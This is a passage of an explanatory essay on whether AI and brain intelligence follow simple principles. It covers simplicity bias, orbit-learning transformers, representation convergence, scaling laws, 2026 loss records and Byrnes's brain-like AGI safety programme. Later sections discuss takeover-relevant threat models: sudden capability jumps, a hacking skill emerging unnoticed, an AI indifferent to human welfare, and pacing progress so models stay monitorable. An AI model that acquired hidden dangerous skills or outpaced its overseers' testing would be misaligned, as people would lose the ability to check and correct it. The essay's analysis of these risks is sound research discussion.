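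The bound describes random weights, but training does not choose weights at random. In these small networks the difference mattered little. Mingard and colleagues calculated how often random weights that fit the training data would give a function of each complexity, and gradient descent produced much the same proportions. They also trained networks on two standard image datasets, where a wider range of initial weights again led to more errors. Those networks were too large for the full calculation, so there is only indirect evidence that the same mechanism is at work in them.

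This is good evidence that the learned solution tends to be about as simple as the data allow, at least in small networks. It is weaker evidence about language models. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds. Their measure also applies only to the function a network computes, and a network could compute a simple function in a complicated way.

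### Planets without gravity

The orbits of planets are a natural test, because the law behind them is short and well known. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r between them, and G is a constant.

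In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions over time. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

To find out what the model had learned, they used a method they call an inductive bias probe. They made 100 small datasets in which each answer was a simple function of a planet's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on each dataset (trained it a little further) and recorded its predictions for other orbits. If the model had organised its knowledge around these states, its copies would have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. But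 they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When they gave a simple learner the true states instead, the same search found Newton's law every time.

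Unknown masses don't seem to explain the errors. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a model can't work out the mass from the orbit, and it can't calculate the force without the mass. But in a test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which do affect each other's paths, and the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁ / e^r, was again wrong.

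A more serious limitation is that the model could predict the training data perfectly without learning about gravity. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse and Kepler's geometry was enough. The experiment shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the law behind the data, but not that it would miss the law if accurate prediction required it.

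Results from Othello point the same way. Vafa and colleagues took models trained to predict legal Othello moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. Many different boards allow the same moves, so the models could predict those moves without distinguishing between the boards. This fits the circuit studies that found special rules in Othello-GPT, but a bias towards simplicity would also explain it, since a function that ignores irrelevant differences is simpler. The models did poorly on new tasks that depended on the whole board, which is evidence against their ability being general.

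### Kepler's solution or Newton's

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the way Vafa and colleagues had set up the training caused much of the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code, which started out random, rather than giving the model positions as ordinary numbers. The codes for neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike at first than the codes for bins on opposite sides of the solar system. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the codes represented the layout of space only roughly, and a network needs accurate distances to calculate gravity.

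Using fewer bins helps. In experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that when the number of bins doubles, a model needs about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Using plain numbers instead of bins avoids this problem, but small errors then build up as the model predicts one position after another, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from errors.

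With both changes, the transformer learned a compact solution, but it was Kepler's description of the orbit as an ellipse. When the model could use the last 100 positions, a linear probe could recover the ellipse's size and shape from the model's internal activity almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit), but it recovered the gravitational force less well (R² ≈ 0.9).

To get Newton's solution, Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions. Two are enough, because over a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

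r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + g(r(t)) Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity g at its current position. Two points are too few to determine an ellipse, so the model had to compute the pull. The results reversed, with the probe recovering the force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999) and the ellipse less well (R² ≈ 0.9).

Both models were transformers trained on the same kind of data, so those two factors alone don't determine which law a network learns. The result also depends on how developers encode the inputs and how much of the past the model can use. The model with the longer context learned Kepler's solution and predicted orbits more accurately, because using many points reduces the effect of noise. Developers who cared only about accuracy would have chosen that model.

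This only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law, but scientists looking for an unknown law would not have that knowledge. Their simulations also had a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the model never had to learn how force depends on mass. The linear probes show that the network contains information about force, but not that it would apply this information to a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests.

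### Do networks converge?

If simple solutions are easier to find, different networks might end up with similar ones. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that as networks grow and learn more tasks, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real objects. On this hypothesis, images and text are both partial views of the same world, and a good enough network can reconstruct that world from either.

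Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on many tasks represented images more similarly than the weaker ones did. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. If each model lists an item's ten nearest neighbours, fewer than two of the ten match on average. Chance would give about 0.01 with about 1,000 items.

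They suggest three causes. A network that does many tasks has fewer solutions available, a larger network is more likely to contain the best one, and simplicity bias steers networks away from needlessly complicated solutions. They expect this bias to grow stronger as networks get bigger, but the theory of simplicity bias gives little support for this. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that once a network is large enough to represent every function, adding weights hardly changes how probable each function is.

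Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks score as more similar by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the captions and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between one common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for agreement about neighbours stayed near 0.85. The networks agree on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart items are.

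Networks can also look similar for reasons unrelated to learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more similar to one another (0.864) than trained ones were (0.612), which suggests that much of the measured similarity comes from their shared architecture. It concludes that language models represent their inputs in a similar way but reason about them differently.

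Even strong agreement between networks would not prove that they represent the world as it is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from philosophy. If part of a network responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights, it might represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Two networks could both respond this way, and measuring their similarity would not show which description is correct.

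The shared neighbours are encouraging for Wentworth's natural abstractions programme because they suggest that different networks group things in similar ways. But translating one network's concepts into another's would require much more agreement than this.

### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that networks trained in the usual way are badly organised inside, even when they perform well. Their evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour. Because there are so few possible inputs, researchers can also display every neuron's activity as a picture.

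Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked pictures they liked and a program bred new variations from them. One of them draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull. The outputs matched, but the evolved network's internal patterns were much more orderly. The researchers call the disorder in the trained network a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because several unconnected parts do what one part could do, and entangled because changing one feature also changes unrelated ones. For example, changing someone's hair colour in an image generator might also change the leaves in the background.

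Both networks compute the same function, so the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured can't distinguish between them. Measures of representational similarity could miss the difference too, because two networks may represent the same pictures as similar even if one recognises faces with a single mechanism and the other with twenty. The Platonic and fractured hypotheses can therefore both be true, in which case different networks could represent the same things as similar without containing a compact method for anything.

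Kumar and colleagues describe the skull as a toy example, and it favours fracture in at least one way. A network that draws only one picture gains nothing from reusing its parts, whereas a language model has to use the same concept in many contexts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) supports the more optimistic view. It studies transformers trained on sequences from several independent sources. A network could track every combination of the sources' states, which takes 242 dimensions in one experiment, or track each source separately, which takes 10. The paper presents its results as evidence that transformers favour tracking the sources separately.

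The training method also matters. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that learns to compress the first one's activity, and penalised the first network when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had more symmetrical internal patterns. A transformer learning division modulo 97 typically generalised in about a twelfth of the training steps it needed with weight decay alone. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for large language models, but these results suggest that gradient descent does not inevitably produce disorder.

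### Simple for a network

What counts as simple depends on what a system can already do in one step. Newton's law takes about a dozen symbols to write down, but only for readers who already understand multiplication, mass and distance. The network in the original orbit experiment started with 7,000 unrelated codes for each coordinate, so it first had to learn which positions were close together. In the Picbreeder networks, some neurons compute a bell-shaped curve, which has the same value on the left as on the right, so one neuron is enough to make a picture symmetrical. A network without such neurons has to build the same symmetry from several parts.

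The mathematics of description length does not remove this difficulty. Switching programming languages adds at most a constant number of bits to a description, which is negligible when the description is very long, but a physical law is very short. If expressing "distance" in the network's terms takes 1,000 bits, that is much longer than the law itself, and a function that looks absurd to a physicist may have a shorter description in those terms.

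Theorists also judge simplicity across many problems at once. Newton's law justifies its complexity because the same few symbols cover planets, tides and falling apples. A network that only predicts orbits doesn't benefit from that breadth, so an ellipse is at least as good a solution. More varied training should favour a shared law more, which is the most plausible part of the case for convergence.

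A preference for simplicity can even lead a network away from the law behind the data. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a problem is hard, a very simple solution probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, "green background" is a simpler test for cows than anything about their shape, but it will fail for a cow on a beach. Mingard and colleagues saw a mild version of this in their small networks. Those with the strong bias usually learned a function simpler than the correct one. So people who argue that training will find a certain rule because it is simple, including a rule about an AI's goals, need to show that the rule is simple for the network and not only for themselves.

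## What do scaling laws and the pace of AI progress show?

Nobody has analyzed a frontier model as thoroughly as researchers have analyzed the small networks that draw skulls or do clock arithmetic. But the average error of large language models follows a simple formula, and both sides of the debate cite it as evidence.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of a text, a stage called pretraining. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how they measure the model's error. For example, they give the model the words "I really like", look up the probability it assigns to the actual next word, "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average of these values over many tokens is the loss, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39. At 50%,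 the loss would be 0.69.

A scaling law relates the loss L to the number of weights N:

L(N) ≈ L∞ + cN^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants c and α are fitted to real models, and similar formulas describe the effect of more training data. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured α at about 0.083 for six models in the Pythia family, the smallest of which has 19 million weights. A seventh model, with 6.4 billion weights, did not fit the curve well. With this exponent, making a model ten times as large reduces the loss above L∞ by about 17%, and halving that loss requires a model about 4,200 times as large.

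Supporters of simple principles can point out that these gains came from enlarging the same kind of network, without a new method for each new ability. This is evidence that the learning procedure is simple, but much weaker evidence about the learned solution. The loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so it could fall smoothly even if each prediction depended on its own special rule. Similarly, a life insurer can predict quite accurately how many of a million customers will die next year, although they will die of thousands of different causes.

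### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud and colleagues turned this possibility into a mathematical model. They suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or some other basic skill, and a network either has it or doesn't. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the k-th most useful one matters for a fraction p_k of all predictions, where

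p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the predictions that depend on it. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that depend on something the network hasn't learned. For large n, it is roughly proportional to the area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) from n onwards, which is n^(−α)/α. The removable loss therefore falls as a power law, in proportion to n^(−α).

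If α = 0.5, the hundredth quantum matters a thousandth as often as the first. Going from 100 quanta to 10,000 cuts the removable loss by 90%, since 100^(−0.5) = 1/10. With Pythia's exponent, the same hundredfold increase would cut it by only about 32%.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of weights, so a network ten times as large holds ten times as many quanta. The loss therefore falls with network size by the same exponent, α, as with the number of quanta. Extra data helps less, because rare quanta are also rare in the training text. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the exponent for data is α/(α+1). For α = 0.5 this is 1/3, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts the loss by a factor of about 4.6, compared with 10 for the same increase in network size.

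Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network must determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions, out of 100, is odd or even. The positions differ from puzzle to puzzle, so solving one doesn't solve another, and some puzzles come up much more often than others. As the researchers enlarged the networks and the training data, the average loss followed a power law. But the networks learned each puzzle quite abruptly, roughly from most to least common. A smooth curve can therefore come from a network that is only learning unrelated rules.

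The evidence from real text is weaker. If the quanta model is right, Pythia's scaling exponent implies that the use of quanta should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped tokens that would change its weights in similar ways during training. Some groups looked like real skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is consistent with the prediction but also with quite different ones.

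A bigger problem is that the loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, whereas a token that depends on a single quantum should show one sudden drop. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if most tokens depend on many quanta, but they acknowledge that it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process without separate quanta.

### The same curve without separate skills

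Michaud and colleagues credit one smooth explanation to Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. It starts from the number of dimensions, d, in which the data vary. Suppose a network approximates a hilly landscape with N flat tiles. On a two-dimensional map, quadrupling the number of tiles halves the width of each. In d dimensions, the width shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to the width, the scaling exponent is 1/d.

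Two dimensions then give an exponent of 0.5, the same curve as in the quanta example, and twelve give 0.083, the same as Pythia's. Other ways of approximating the landscape would match these exponents with different numbers of dimensions. The loss alone therefore doesn't show whether a network is adding to a list of skills or approximating the landscape in ever finer detail.

Superposition can also produce a power law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studies a toy model that represents more features than it has dimensions. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling a network's width halves the interference between its features. When the network represents every feature with overlap, its loss is inversely proportional to its width for a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of open models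 matched this prediction. On this account, a larger network mostly represents the same things more clearly, whereas in the quantization model it learns new things.

This is compatible with the finding that most individual neurons have one main function. The neuron studies examined neurons inside layers, while a network's width is the length of the list of numbers that layers pass to one another. Concepts could overlap in that list even if the neurons that take it as input are easy to understand.

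Accounts based on heuristics also don't have to assume that the use of skills follows a power law. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives scaling from how a network jumps from one set of heuristics to a better one, without explicitly assuming this.

So loss curves alone can't show whether the learned solution is simple. To choose between the explanations, researchers could train several copies of a model at each size and check whether the same predictions improve suddenly at the same size in every copy. Michaud and colleagues trained only one model at each size, so some of the sudden improvements they saw may have been noise. But smooth curves are evidence against the view that every stretch of progress needs a new idea about intelligence, because increasing model size and data alone lowered the loss over a wide range.

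### One number for many benchmarks

A low loss is useful only if it leads to abilities people care about. Developers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) compared about 100 public models and found that a few underlying numbers per model accounted for their performance. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned computing power into ability, but otherwise followed the same pattern. Scores on simple benchmarks also predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents, which carry out a series of actions.

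In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues went further and placed models and benchmarks on a single scale. The research group Epoch AI uses a scale of this kind for mathematics in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). The probability that a model with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(θ − d)))

Here d is the question's difficulty, and s is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals d has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If s = 1 and the model's ability is 3 points above d, the chance is 95%. The formula gives each model a single ability by design, so the evidence for a general factor is how well that number predicts many different scores.

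Even a perfect fit would not prove that one mechanism produces the scores. In the quantization model, a network's abilities depend on a single number, how many quanta it has learned. Models would therefore line up exactly on one scale of ability, even if the quanta had nothing in common except the order in which networks learn them. Similarly, richer countries tend to have better roads, hospitals and universities, but this doesn't show that all three work by the same mechanism. The general factor in benchmarks may mostly measure how much training a model has had and how efficient that training was.

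A more informative test would be to improve a model at one kind of task and see what else gets better. Developers have done something like this with reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that turn out well) to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures when these models arrived. All three are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers have trained hardest. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

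This suggests that part of the gain was specific to what developers trained for. The evidence is limited because WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change in pace.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the number of insights

If intelligence follows from a few principles, a few discoveries might account for most of the progress towards it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a small group might find the key insights, and that their system could then improve its own design until it was far more capable than everyone else, perhaps within weeks or less. He often argued that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same structure, but only humans build rockets, so a fairly small change in design can apparently make an enormous difference.

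Hanson thought that most of a mind's power comes from the many particular things it knows and can do, and that nobody acquires all of these at once. Innovators copy and trade with each other, so a single project rarely gets far ahead of the world. He thought growth could speed up enormously, as it had when industry replaced farming, but he expected much of the economy to speed up together.

Each side was partly right, and their main points were less opposed than they looked. The core learning procedure turned out to be short and general, and it did not need separate programs for language, chess and chemistry. But it needed vast amounts of text and computing power, the systems' knowledge came from training on what people had already written, and several companies built systems with similar abilities within months of each other.

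### The records of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that modern AI may look like a collection of techniques for specific abilities, but that these techniques mostly harness intelligence from a "much simpler and less interpretable process". That process is training a network to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Pachocki claims that the learning procedure is simple, not that people can easily understand what it produces.

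OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The probability is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens.

| Point in the record | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
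| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small changes in a model's average prediction loss can accompany very large changes in what it can do. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

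In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a fit of two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. But the loss did not fall steadily in the first period. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a drop that would have taken more than three and a half years at the slow rate. Then, as Don't Worry About the Vase notes, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. This looks more like two falls separated by a long pause than a slow, steady decline that suddenly sped up.

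The pause may also explain the speed of the second fall. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research all at once, along with more computing power. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had similarly described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. gw treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. Raschka likewise expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. If they are right, the steepest part of the curve did not require a deep insight.

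Some of the acceleration could also come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this concern, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. Recent models also train on more code, which could lower their loss on code in particular. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that for 19 open models it made little difference whether the test used code, web pages or other text, though OpenAI's models may differ.

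While the pretraining loss stayed flat, OpenAI's models kept getting more capable, mostly because of reasoning and other training after pretraining. Reasoning is the best recent candidate for a single insight with a large effect. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. But Epoch could not attribute the gain to any single change, because within a few months developers had used more reinforcement learning, used more computation for each answer and had models write out their reasoning.

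Knowing the idea may not have been enough to benefit from it. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist observed that OpenAI's best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with its research. nostalgebraist asks why the cause shouldn't simply be large-scale training in reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

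Progress outside pretraining is large enough that no single curve captures all of AI progress. At the same pretraining loss, the open models in Ivanov's sample gained about 6.9 points a year on Epoch's general index of ability, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall, so about half of the progress did not depend on better prediction. Loss and capability indices can also disagree about when progress speeds up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss shows a break in trend that two capability indices lack. METR's hypothesis is that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output.

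Developers also find algorithms that reach the same performance with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Their estimate is evidence that progress doesn't come only from bigger computers, but it doesn't show whether a few deep insights or many small improvements were responsible. A sixfold gain could come from one idea that improves efficiency by a factor of six or from ten that each improve it by 20%, since 1.2^10 is about 6.2.

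The contributions of ideas and computing power are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which dividing a network into experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. If a company discovers this method while its training runs are small and then builds much larger computers, it will credit the method with gains that the computers made possible.

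On balance, the records of 2026 suggest that developers have made many improvements, large and small, to one fairly simple procedure. This is consistent with intelligence having a simple core, but it gives little reason to expect the next useful improvement to come from a theory of intelligence.

### Why sudden progress would favour theory

If AI improves gradually, researchers can try an alignment method on current models, see how it fails and fix it before the next models arrive. Christiano's approach of supervising increasingly capable systems step by step relies on this. But if a new system is far more capable than its predecessors and works differently, developers may learn little about it from tests on those predecessors, and they may not get a second attempt. That would favour having a theory first, as MIRI wanted. This possibility is one reason Steven Byrnes, who expects a new, brain-like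 kind of AI to arrive suddenly, works on understanding such systems in advance.

A sudden jump would not have to come from a single insight. Once AI systems do most AI research, they could make many small discoveries in quick succession. Davidson describes models of this process that depend on one ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to research

If r is greater than 1, better algorithms speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, so progress accelerates even without new hardware. If r is less than 1, progress gradually slows. Estimates of r from recent history could be too high because some algorithmic gains depended on larger computers. During an acceleration driven by algorithms, computing power would grow more slowly than algorithms improved.

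Davidson illustrates the correction with another invented example. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests the new algorithms with the 2025 amount of computation, it might find that they match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which would make them only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and wants them to publish the data that would show how large it is.

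Gradual progress can also be too fast for testing to keep up. If a fall in loss that used to take seven years takes one, there may still be several models along the way, but researchers have much less time to study each of them. A particular ability can also change suddenly while loss falls smoothly. In the quantization model with Pythia's exponent, the millionth most useful skill matters for about one prediction in 40 million, so a model could acquire it all at once without any visible effect on the loss curve. If that skill were a way to break into computer systems, developers would suddenly face a new danger while progress seemed steady. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a skill by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, but people would have to think of the dangerous skill first.

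Pachocki proposes deliberately making AI progress more gradual. As Anthropic's chief science officer describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in a limit based on loss, because it would not cover the reinforcement learning that later teaches models to solve science problems and write code. If Ivanov's result for open models applies to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Halving it would give researchers twice as long to test their methods on each generation of models, but would do less for anyone whose plan depends on a theory that may take decades to find.

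## Does the brain run on one learning algorithm?

People hold conversations, grow crops and prove theorems with the same kind of brain. If one learning algorithm explains all of this, the brain is a working example of the simple-principles view. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks one algorithm explains most of it, and has based a forecast and an alignment programme on that belief.

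### Byrnes's argument

In 2025, Byrnes argued that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a more or less uniform learning algorithm with random initial settings, and that human intelligence mostly comes from it. For readers who doubt this, he also gives an argument about the whole brain. Its design has to fit into the genome, which has only about 25,000 genes and must also cover the rest of the body. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet the human design was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. These have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah, so evolution can't have supplied a special rule for each. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which language models lack and which someone may find suddenly.

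The premises, if true, imply that a fairly compact learning algorithm exists, but not that it differs from the algorithms AI developers already use or that its discovery would be sudden. Byrnes argues for those two claims separately. He infers that the algorithm is still unknown because neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and no simulation based on them does anything impressive. He also expects a brain-like system to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, instead of imitating human text. Most of the effort would then go into reaching human level, and going far beyond it would take little more.

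He therefore expects no more than about 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years, between the first impressive results and superintelligence, which would leave little time to test alignment methods on weaker versions. He thinks training would need 2 × 10^22 operations, about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so tens of thousands of groups could afford it. He guesses that superintelligence will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but doesn't rule out earlier or later dates.

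The hardware estimate is especially uncertain. Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough to run and even train a system with human abilities. A critic replied that the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, or the memory of about 3,000 cards with 32 gigabytes each. But nobody knows whether an AI would need a stored number for every synapse.

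When people ask why nobody has already found such a powerful algorithm, Byrnes answers that some problems are hard. His example in 2025 was the Riemann hypothesis, which had long resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize. He added that a proof can be hard to find even if it looks elegant in hindsight. AI's recent results in mathematics count against a different part of his argument, the claim that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for language models. Byrnes can reply that being good at mathematics is not enough. In June 2026 he compared language models to chess engines, which keep improving at chess without becoming able to do everything else. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help.

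### A learning part and a steering part

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that works from the start. The first part includes the cortex and the cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. At birth, its output is no more useful to the animal than random signals. The second part is mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus.

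In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes calls the smaller part the steering subsystem, because it sends rewards and other training signals to the learning part. It also controls reflexes. Mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey, and the circuit for this seems to be in the brainstem. The genome could not connect the reflex to the visual cortex instead, because what each mouse sees determines which neurons there come to represent birds. Different rewards can also explain why animals with similar learning algorithms behave differently. In Byrnes's simplified example, squirrels get a reward for burying nuts and people get one for gaining social status.

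People also care about things that no gene could describe, such as a colleague's good opinion. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Byrnes accounts for this by proposing that the learning part contains perhaps hundreds or thousands of circuits that predict what the steering part is about to do. For example, babies laugh when someone tickles them because the steering part detects a slight threat in a safe setting. A circuit that learns to predict laughter from the baby's other brain activity could later respond to a joke.

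Byrnes compares the genome's instructions for the steering part to tax software, which has separate lines of code for particular states' forms. His theory therefore includes a bag of heuristics, but evolution supplied them, and they mostly concern what an animal wants and how it reacts, not how it reasons.

### Copying human social instincts

Anyone who builds a brain-like AI will have to write its reward function, the code that determines which outcomes count as good. Byrnes thinks intelligence requires some innate drives, probably including curiosity, but not kindness, since some very capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts. Developers could leave these instincts out and still get a capable AI, which would then be indifferent to human welfare. He expects this to happen by default.

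*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward* describes two ways to prevent it. Developers could try to give the AI a particular goal, such as designing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects. Or they could find the circuits behind human social instincts and install an edited version, perhaps with more compassion and no pleasure in other people's misfortunes. Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about the second path because human instincts do sometimes lead to altruism, while the first path has no precedent in nature.

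An AI that copied the brain's circuits would probably grow up without a human body or a human community, and its developers might understand only the most important of those circuits. They therefore could not rely on looking at people to predict its behaviour. They would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to produce moral behaviour, which Byrnes describes as a textbook that nobody has written. A loving upbringing would not be enough without the right instincts, since people who have raised wolves or chimpanzees as part of the family have sometimes lost limbs.

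Byrnes summarises his latest changes to the programme in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. He added research on designing reward functions, because reinforcement learning researchers have paid far more attention to maximising rewards than to choosing them. He also warned against relying on interpretability. Researchers might be able to explain any one concept in a brain-like AI, but it would have millions of them and would keep changing as it learned. Because it would keep learning, developers could choose its early experiences but not its later ones.

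The programme needs the innate rules behind social behaviour to be few and clear enough to copy, even though the learned solution can be complex. Byrnes thinks these rules are fairly simple functions of their inputs, but neuroscientists have not yet worked out what most of them are.

### Columns and rewired ferrets

The idea that the cortex is uniform comes from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons in the same vertical column responded to the same kind of stimulus on the same part of the body, while neurons slightly to one side often responded to another kind. He later proposed that columns like these make up the whole neocortex, the six-layered sheet that forms most of the human cortex, and that they all perform the same basic operation on different inputs.

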